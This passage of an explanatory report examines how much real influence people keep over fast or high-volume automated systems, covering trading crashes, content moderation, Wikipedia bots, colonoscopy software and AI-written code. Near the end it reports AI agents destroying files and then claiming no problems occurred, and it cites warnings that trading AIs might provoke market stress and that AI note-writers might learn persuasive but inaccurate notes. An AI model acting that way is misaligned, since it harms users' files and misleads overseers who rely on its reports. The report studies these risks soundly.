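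Johnson and colleagues note for comparison that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that their king is in danger. Events shorter than roughly this were more frequent and had a different statistical pattern. They took this as a sign that at short time scales the market shifts from a mix of people and machines to machines alone, with many programs reacting to each other.

Other researchers doubt the last part. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found that in at least 60% of the events they studied, a single large order accounted for most of the price change. Such an order can use up the offers at the best price, then at the next price, and so on, within milliseconds. A person could have placed that order, so a very short event does not show that a crowd of programs was out of control.

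But the criticism concerns only what starts these events. Whether the cause is one careless order or a hundred interacting programs, nobody can step in within half a second. Any influence people have over such an event must come before it begins.

### When the human step fails

Fast failures can also begin with a person. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but made an error when entering the order and created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times too large. In 2024 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Their final notices describe what happened after the error.

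The trader was strictly in the loop, because the order could not go ahead until they confirmed it. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss them all at once without reading them, and did. Automatic controls then blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

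The human step failed when the trader had as much time as they wanted. Later, with the sale under way, the same person had real influence and stopped more than 99% of what the program had left to sell. This was possible because the program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day. If it had tried to sell everything at once, cancelling might have been useless. So slowing a machine down can be worthwhile even when nobody expects it to fail, since more of its work is still undone when someone notices an error.

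The automatic block worked better than the 711 warnings, but not well enough. According to the FCA, the firm had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason for one trader to sell $444 billion of shares in a day, so a simple upper limit would have worked.

### Controls that work at machine speed

Firms and exchanges use three main kinds of control that can act before a person does.

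| Control | What it does | Effect on the time budget | What people choose beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects an order before it reaches the market | Prevents the damage it covers | The largest order, price difference or total exposure to allow |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Shortens the time to act | Who may use it, or what triggers it |
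| Trading halt | Stops trades in a security or a whole market for a set time | Stops the damage while others respond | The price movement that triggers it, and how long it lasts |

US law already required pre-trade limits when Knight's router failed. The SEC's market access rule obliges brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under that rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC's order against Knight suggests a simple check, comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Millions of orders went out for 212 that came in, so a program could have found the fault almost immediately.

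A kill switch that someone has to press removes only the last delay. At Knight, one would have helped only after somebody had decided to press it, and the staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause. A switch that trips automatically when losses reach a set limit removes all three delays. Knight had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

A five-minute trading halt gives a person time to read the news, telephone a colleague and decide whether to buy, while a five-second halt is mainly useful to programs. After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Exchanges have since replaced that rule with price bands that follow the share's recent average price.

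Kirilenko and colleagues favour short automatic pauses in trading followed by a coordinated reopening, rather than taxes or fees on fast trading. One advantage is that a pause stops everyone at once, whereas a firm that paused alone to think would lose business to faster rivals.

### Whether a rule set in advance counts as influence

Nobody decided to stop the E-mini when the exchange's safeguard paused trading, but the exchange's staff still seem to have influenced the outcome in the direction they intended. They had set the safeguard to act when waiting orders would push the price more than 6 index points beyond the last price. If they had chosen 60 points, the pause would probably have come later or not at all.

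A rule set in advance can give people real influence even over cases too fast for anyone to handle individually. For example, an electrician chooses a household fuse that will blow at a certain current. That choice determines when the power is cut, even if the electrician is absent, and the fuse blows far faster than anyone watching the wires could react.

The definition of real influence requires the outcome to change in the direction the person intended. Without this requirement, people would have influence over whatever any machine does, because every program is the result of someone's past decisions. Power Peg was a set of instructions that people had written in advance, and in 2012 it did something no one at Knight wanted. The fund's selling program followed its instructions exactly, but its owners presumably did not want to sell into a market with no buyers. In both cases, the people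 behind the instructions did not have real influence over the result, even though the instructions had a large effect on events.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition helps explain the difference. A rule carries human influence only while it responds to the reasons people had for making it. Selling at 9% of volume made sense because high volume usually means many buyers. Although the program was working perfectly, the rule no longer tracked that reason once the volume came from a few fast traders passing the same contracts around.

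Rules fail in this way when something happens that their writers did not foresee. Knight's router had a price limit, which held a customer's order to within 9.5% of the best current price. But the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders that caused the disaster. Even for other orders, it would have allowed any number of mistaken trades at ordinary prices. The Chicago safeguard had a similar gap. It stopped trading in the E-mini, but many individual shares continued to fall.

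Adding a rule after each failure may not prevent a different one. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but ten months later another of its systems sent mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only a repeat of the same problem, instead of asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

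Limits on the total amount at risk are more robust, because whoever sets them doesn't have to foresee the cause of a failure. An enforced limit on Knight's unexplained positions would have stopped the router even though nobody remembered Power Peg. But such limits also stop large trades that are sound, and people will be tempted to raise them after each false alarm. To set a limit well, a person has to judge how much loss is tolerable, which they can do without understanding every program the limit applies to.

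People must also decide what a system should do when no rule fits. Stopping is the obvious default and was clearly right for Knight. But when many firms stopped at once in May 2010, they removed the buyers that everyone else needed. A default that is good for a single firm can therefore be bad for the network, and only somebody responsible for the whole market can correct it.

Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." People influence a fast machine almost entirely through what they decide before it runs and how they revise it afterwards.

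### AI in trading in 2025 and 2026

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fairly simple instructions written by people. A trading system that learns its own strategy from data is harder to limit in advance, because its designers may not know which situations it will exploit. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such a system might learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make it more likely. This could happen without any instruction to cause a crisis, if crises had been profitable in training and nobody had prohibited the system from provoking one.

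The Committee's other main concern was that if many firms rely on the same few AI models or the same data, they may take similar positions and sell together when prices fall. Pre-trade limits would not prevent this, because each firm could stay within its own limits while the market collapsed. A kill switch would help only if some firms pressed it and others did not, so trading halts would have to interrupt the selling. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund had already advised authorities to review how they set these halts, given faster AI-driven price movements.

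It is hard to say how close markets are to this. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, UK financial firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. But the survey covered all kinds of financial work, not just trading. It also recorded whether people were involved, not whether they had time to change the result, so Citigroup's trader would have counted as human involvement.

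International monitoring has not shown whether people can act in time, either. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in tracking how firms use AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and called for stress tests designed around AI. Such a test could measure the time budget directly by starting a simulated fault without warning and recording how long staff took to notice, understand and stop it, and how much the firm lost meanwhile.

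## Checking volume: how much people actually see in content moderation

*Content moderation* means deciding which posts break a platform's rules or the law and what to do about them. Social media companies usually have hours or days to decide, so speed is less of a problem for them than for traders. Their main problem is volume, because the largest platforms make millions of these decisions a day. People can review only a small share of them, so their influence depends largely on which posts reach them.

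### From a written rule to a removed post

Suppose a classified-ads site bans the sale of live animals, and a user posts "Rabbit free to a good home, cage £20." The site's policy staff, who wrote the rule, can decide whether giving away a rabbit and charging for the cage counts as a sale, and their answer applies to every such post.

Labellers then read thousands of old posts and mark each one as allowed or banned. If the rule doesn't mention cages, they settle the question through their marking, perhaps without noticing. Contractors do much of this work. OKDIARIO's *Meta acelera con la IA y prescinde de cientos que la entrenaron* describes workers at Covalen, a Dublin company that serves Meta, who checked the output of Meta's AI models against Meta's rules and wrote prompts to make the models break them.

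A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, learns from the labelled examples and gives each new post a score from 0 to 1. In this example, the scores work as probabilities, so about 70 of every 100 posts that score 0.70 break the rule. The rabbit post scores 0.70. The engineers who chose the training data influenced that score, but nobody has reviewed the post itself yet.

The site removes every post that scores 0.95 or more, leaves up every post below 0.30, and sends the rest to a queue for human review. Managers or engineers choose these two thresholds, and so decide which posts human reviewers see.

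A reviewer takes the rabbit post from the queue and decides whether it stays. If the reviewer removes it, the user can appeal, and a second reviewer may restore it. The second reviewer sees the post only if the user notices the removal and thinks an appeal is worth the effort.

Engineers later add the reviewers' decisions and appeal results to the labelled examples and retrain the classifier. A reviewer who allows the rabbit may therefore slightly lower the scores of similar posts next month. But posts that score below 0.30 never reach a reviewer unless someone reports them, so the classifier may keep missing a kind of violation because nobody has labelled it. The site could find such gaps by having reviewers read a random sample of low-scoring posts, although most of those posts would be harmless.

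### Reviewers and thresholds

If a million posts a day enter a site's review queue and each takes 60 seconds, review takes 60 million seconds a day. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, so the site needs about 2,083 reviewers at work every day. At 10 seconds a post, it needs about 347. Both figures are minimums, since they leave no time for breaks, training or second opinions. If each reviewer works five days a week, the site must employ about 2,917 people to fill the 2,083 daily shifts.

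A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each post gets through 2,880 posts in an eight-hour shift. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise an advertisement for a puppy, but not to watch a three-minute video or look up an unfamiliar slang word. On harder posts, the reviewer can therefore overrule the classifier but has little basis for judging whether it is right, and may simply accept its decision, a tendency called automation bias.

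A company that cannot afford 2,083 reviewers can also move the thresholds so that fewer posts go to review. Suppose 200,000 of the million posts in the queue score between 0.90 and 0.95, and 300,000 score between 0.30 and 0.40.

| Change | Posts a day that nobody reviews any more | Reviewers saved, at 60 seconds a post | Expected mistakes a day among those posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from 0.90 instead of 0.95 | 200,000 removed | 417 | 15,000 harmless posts removed |
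| Review from 0.40 instead of 0.30 | 300,000 left up | 625 | 105,000 rule-breaking posts left up |

Together the two changes halve the queue and determine the outcome for 500,000 posts a day, while one reviewer working at 60 seconds a post decides 480 a day. The last column overstates the harm because reviewers would also have made some mistakes with these posts, but no individual reviewer could cause or prevent errors on this scale.

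As with the hospital's alarm threshold, whoever sets these thresholds has far more influence over the number and kind of mistakes than any reviewer does, but relies on reviewers to learn what each setting lets through. An organisation that asks people to approve some of an AI agent's actions similarly has to decide which actions need approval.

In January 2025, Meta said it would set much higher confidence thresholds for automated removals and wait for a user report before acting on less serious violations. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta later said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, it reported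 small increases in bullying and violent content on Facebook. Meta had also relaxed some of its rules, so the new thresholds may not explain the whole change.

### What platforms report in Europe

The fullest public figures on moderation come from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The law requires platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" for each restriction, let them appeal, and publish regular reports. Online platforms also send these statements to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, it showed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. That is about 21 million decisions a day, and reviewing each one for a minute would take about 44,000 reviewers. However, a large share of the decisions concern product listings on shopping sites rather than social media posts.

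TikTok relies more on automation. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. That leaves about 6.1 million removals for the 3,738 moderators TikTok reported for the EU, an average of about 1,640 each in six months, or roughly 13 per working day. The moderators must have looked at many more posts, but the count excludes those they left up.

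The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise these appeals and forbids platforms from deciding them by automated means alone. Users choose which decisions to appeal and may leave many wrong ones unchallenged, so the 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

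Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a full year at one of these bodies. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions. In the 2,907 decisions where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 63% of platforms' decisions to leave a post up, compared with 52% of their decisions to remove one.

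In the other 7,378 decisions, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Most of these concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible requests about suspensions but could review and decide fewer than 150 by the end of March. Its decisions are not binding, and platforms do not consistently tell it whether they have complied. A user who wins by default but never gets the account back has had no real influence on the outcome.

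Another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. User Rights reports that platforms ultimately handled the content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases, but that figure includes cases in which it agreed with the platform and so recommended no change. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta has not given users a compliant way to report illegal content or challenge decisions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

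### What the platforms' figures cannot show

Platforms do not agree on what counts as automated. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025 with 630 million statements in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their statements as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its statements as free of automation, yet it had acted on nearly all of the content the day it appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible. Totals also differ between the two sources. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative against content that broke its terms, but the database contains only about 170,000.

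Accuracy figures can also mislead. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that get flagged. These figures would fit a system that checked a million videos, of which about 10,800 broke the rules, and caught 16 of them while wrongly flagging 3 others. It would be right about almost every video because most videos are harmless, yet it would miss nearly every violation. That seems implausible for YouTube's moderation as a whole, so the company may have calculated recall in an unusual way. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounded to 100% and a recall of 52%.

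The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* said that about 10% of the items the company removed were mistakes, and that these mistakes were less than 0.1% of all items posted. The highlights of Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give only the smaller figure, less than 0.1% of "hundreds of billions" of items in a quarter, which could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items.

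Someone also has to decide what the right moderation decision was. Meta estimates how common violations are by having reviewers label samples of content. Its estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta now also uses AI to help with this measurement, so AI will help judge the results of moderation that AI increasingly carries out.

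The database's most serious gap for measuring human influence is that it contains only restrictions. If a classifier flags a post and a reviewer clears it, the platform sends no statement, so outsiders cannot calculate how often reviewers override the machine. They also cannot estimate the reviewers' catch rate, because the statements do not identify the posts.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers in 2020

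In March 2020, the pandemic kept YouTube's staff out of its offices, and the company let its software remove more videos without human review. This was a rare natural experiment, because an outside event forced a large platform to cut human review and the company published figures for the quarters before and after. The classifiers of 2020 were much weaker than today's language models, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

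| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |

Users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but the appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. This suggests that the extra removals included many more mistakes and that reviewers had previously prevented such mistakes. Because users appealed so few removals, most of the wrongly removed videos probably stayed down.

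The comparison has several weaknesses. The first quarter already included two weeks of the new arrangement, and removals varied considerably even before it, with about 9 million in the second quarter of 2019. YouTube also explained in an August 2020 blog post that it could have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, but chose to remove more videos and accept more mistakes. For violent extremism and child safety it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those categories more than tripled. The figures therefore combine the effects of losing reviewers and of deliberately having the software remove videos more readily. In September YouTube told the *Financial Times* that it was bringing back more human review.

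### Meta and TikTok replace reviewers

TikTok reported 6,354 moderation staff for the EU in October 2024. By the first half of 2026 that number had fallen by 41%, although it was 64 higher than the previous figure. In August 2025 the company also put several hundred moderation jobs in the United Kingdom at risk. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using advances in technology. The Communication Workers Union objected that TikTok was replacing experienced people with immature AI and endangering its users.

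TikTok says 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. If that rate held in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of the software's 98 million removals in the EU were wrong. Human reviewers might have made more mistakes, but the present staff could not have looked at all 98 million.

Meta announced a larger change in March 2026. It said more advanced AI systems would find severe violations such as scams more accurately over the next few years (Meta, 2026). RTÉ reported that the company also planned to rely less on outside vendors and strengthen its own workforce. By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people, and Meta intended to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*,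 The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% to staff instead of requests. That is a different claim, because the requests that still reach people may be the ones that take longest.

The *Financial Times* expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites tests in which its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. One insider objected that the models still removed or quietly hid harmless posts, and that the company had too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

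*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that employees told the *Guardian* in November that some teams had only half their former staff. They also said that the AI handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and that users with complicated cases found it harder to reach anyone who could help. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The numbers are small for platforms of this size, and the increase may only mean that the group received more reports.

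Both sides could be right, because Meta's 13% is an average from its own tests, and a model can beat human reviewers on average while doing worse in a particular language. A single model also tends to repeat the same mistake on every similar post, whereas the mistakes of a thousand reviewers vary. A software fault can also cause repeated mistakes, and in late 2025 one bug briefly more than doubled the number of items Meta wrongly removed.

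Not all the job losses come from replacing reviewers with AI. Telus laid off 2,062 workers in Barcelona in 2025 and gave the end of its Meta contract as the reason, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). In Nairobi, the contractor Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended another contract, but by then Sama was labelling data for Meta and no longer moderating its content (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). Covalen put 720 jobs at risk in Dublin, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, where one worker told reporters that the job was basically training the AI to replace them.

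Meta's language models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so those reviewers still influence what happens to new posts. But a reviewer who has left cannot correct the model when it applies an old decision to a new kind of joke or when a word changes meaning, so someone else has to notice and label such cases.

### Wikipedia's approval of bots

Wikipedia also depends on software that acts faster and more often than people can, but its volunteers decide which programs may run. Anyone who wants to run a bot on the English Wikipedia must describe its task in public, where other editors can question it. The Bot Approvals Group, a small team of experienced volunteers, may then allow a trial, often of about 50 edits, before it approves or refuses the request. Approval covers only the task described. Every edit the bot makes stays in a public history, so other editors can undo it, and administrators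 can block a bot that goes wrong.

One approved bot, ClueBot NG, removes vandalism within seconds without human approval. Its operators set its threshold by choosing the share of good edits it may undo by mistake. According to the bot's documentation, they lowered this limit from 0.25% to 0.1%, and the share of vandalism it caught fell from about 55% to about 40%. They accepted more work for human patrollers so that the bot would undo fewer good edits. Unlike most commercial platforms, they publish the setting, so other editors can argue about it.

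Human patrollers on Wikipedia can still undo bad edits when an anti-vandalism bot stops working. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) studied periods in 2011 when one such bot, ClueBot NG, was not running. Bad edits stayed up nearly twice as long, but people eventually undid them.

The approval process can also miss problems. A bot that gets 2% of its edits wrong has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in a trial of 50 edits. Editors who approve a task may also fail to foresee its effects on people. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) found that Wikipedia's increasingly automated rejection of newcomers' edits helped to explain why fewer well-meaning new editors stayed. Each rejection may have seemed reasonable, but together they left Wikipedia with fewer of the editors it depends on.

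### Community Notes with AI writers

On X, volunteers write Community Notes, which are short comments that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to all users only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X's software works this out by fitting a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

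A note's helpfulness score rises when both sides of a dispute like it, because a shared viewpoint cannot explain those ratings. If only one side likes the note, the model treats the good ratings as an effect of that side's shared viewpoint, and the score stays low. X generally shows a note when its score reaches 0.40.

Since July 2025, X has also allowed AI systems to write notes. They must first qualify by writing test notes, and X labels their published notes as AI-written. Only people can rate notes, and an AI-written note needs the same broad agreement as any other. Raters therefore collectively have real influence over which notes appear, even if they wrote none of them.

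Raters' influence depends on how many notes they can read. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, a group of academics and members of X's Community Notes team, support AI writers but warn that too many notes could overwhelm the raters. They also warn that AI systems trained on the ratings might learn to write convincing but inaccurate notes.

The number of notes was a problem even before AI writers arrived. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes and found that more than 90% had never reached the public. One apparently automated account had submitted over 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and 3.1% of them became public. Some notes fail because they are poor or because the two sides disagree, but others receive too few ratings for X to judge them.

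X's staff also keep considerable influence, since they choose the model and the 0.40 threshold, and their software selects which notes raters see. If AI systems write many more notes and the number of raters stays the same, that selection will increasingly determine which notes have a chance of appearing.

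## Checking comprehension: whether people understand what they approve

A person can see a decision and have time to stop it without being able to judge it. Suppose an AI agent asks a shop owner to approve a change to the shop's payment software. The owner has all afternoon and no other requests to answer, but cannot read code. If the owner approves, they are trusting the agent's general reliability rather than judging the change itself.

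The *comprehension gap* is the difference between what a person must understand to judge a decision and what they actually understand. It grows when decisions get harder and when people forget what they used to know.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from process plants and aircraft, that automation can widen the gap in both ways at once. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly rare and abnormal cases. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the job needs more skill than usual, but it falls to someone who has spent months watching a screen.

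Manual skill fades without use. An operator who was once expert may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people best recall what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. The operator also needs to understand what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this understanding, which someone responding to an alarm cannot do.

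Watching the computer is no easier, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check each decision. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But managers often install the computer because human judgement was not good enough, and then it is unclear why human judgement should settle a disagreement.

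She suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or at least practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate a fault that no one has foreseen. She thought that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

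Bainbridge drew on scattered studies of operators and did not estimate how much skill people lose or how quickly. Researchers in medicine have recently produced some numbers.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

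Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

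They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

A comparison of two periods cannot separate the software's effect from anything else that changed between them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study's adjustments probably did not fully correct for this. The study also lacks data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors find less when they hurry. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), was also cautious about blaming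 AI alone.

The Hospitalist reported that the research team was surprised to find a steeper fall at centres that had initially found more adenomas. Chance may explain part of this, since a centre that does unusually well for three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whether or not it installs new software.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

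| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise while using the software was statistically significant.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still used the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once the software is gone. If so, what the Polish doctors lost may have been more a habit of searching the whole screen than an ability. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Their results don't rule out a moderate loss, since the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher.

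So Bainbridge's prediction has some support here, but one observational study is weak evidence. Even if the loss is real, patients may still be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. The harm would come from whatever the software misses, because the doctor would be less likely to notice it.

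### Code review at twice the volume

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a *pull request*. A colleague reads it, comments on it, and approves it before it merges into the product. The colleague may catch a fault, and also learns how that part of the product works.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and developers were submitting 2.09 times as many as before the target.

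| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

Because the company's total volume had roughly tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

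Yet He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that *revert*, or undo, an earlier one fell slightly. These results don't necessarily mean that review worked as well as before.

The merge rate cannot support that conclusion, since a team that approved everything would merge everything. The rate was also not quite flat, because the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more of them, or authors may have abandoned more.

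Reverts are better evidence, because they record faults that somebody found after the merge. If weaker review had let through a lot of bad code, reverts should have gone up. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

But before anyone can revert a faulty change, they have to notice the fault and trace it to that change. Both steps require understanding the code, so a team that understood its code less well might revert less often. Developers can also leave a faulty change in place and write a fix on top of it. Among developers using AI at April 2026 levels, bug fixes had grown 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

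The flat rates could also have several causes. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer caught, the AI-written code may have had fewer faults, or the missing human reviews may never have stopped many faults, in which case the company lost little by dropping them. Planted errors, or a random sample of changes exempted from human review, could help distinguish these explanations. But none of the rates would show a loss of shared knowledge, which the company would discover when a person had to change code that only an AI had read.

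Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI drew no outside review or comment. But pull requests from four of the five coding agents in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) drew more comments on average than human ones. Similarly, He and colleagues found slightly more human comments on AI-written changes than on other changes by the same author in the same month. When reviewers approve AI code without much review, they therefore seem to do so because they have too much of it, not because AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown and human review comments per line had fallen.

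### Commands without their effects

Unlike a pull request, which lets the reviewer read the whole change, some approval requests leave out what the person has to judge. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports in which AI agents had destroyed, altered or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

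One such command was "python3 setup.py", which runs the instructions in a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but its effect depends on the file's contents, which the prompt does not show, so even a programmer who understands the command can't tell from the prompt what it will do. In another case, a user asked an agent to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed several commands joined on one line and offered to stop asking for approval of the editing command in future.

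The 31 reports are a share of published complaints, so they don't measure how often prompts mislead people in general. Users who never noticed damage had nothing to report. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. Zhong and colleagues link this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up.

People can't rely on asking the agent what it did. In the reports that recorded how an agent responded to the harm, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened. One erased a file and immediately afterward said that no problems had occurred.

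### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Explanations from an AI may not close the gap. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test.

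This can happen even while people's answers improve. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and anyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 800 | 640 | 720 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 200 | 100 | 134 |
| Final answers that are right, out of 1,000 | 740 | 786 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 33% |

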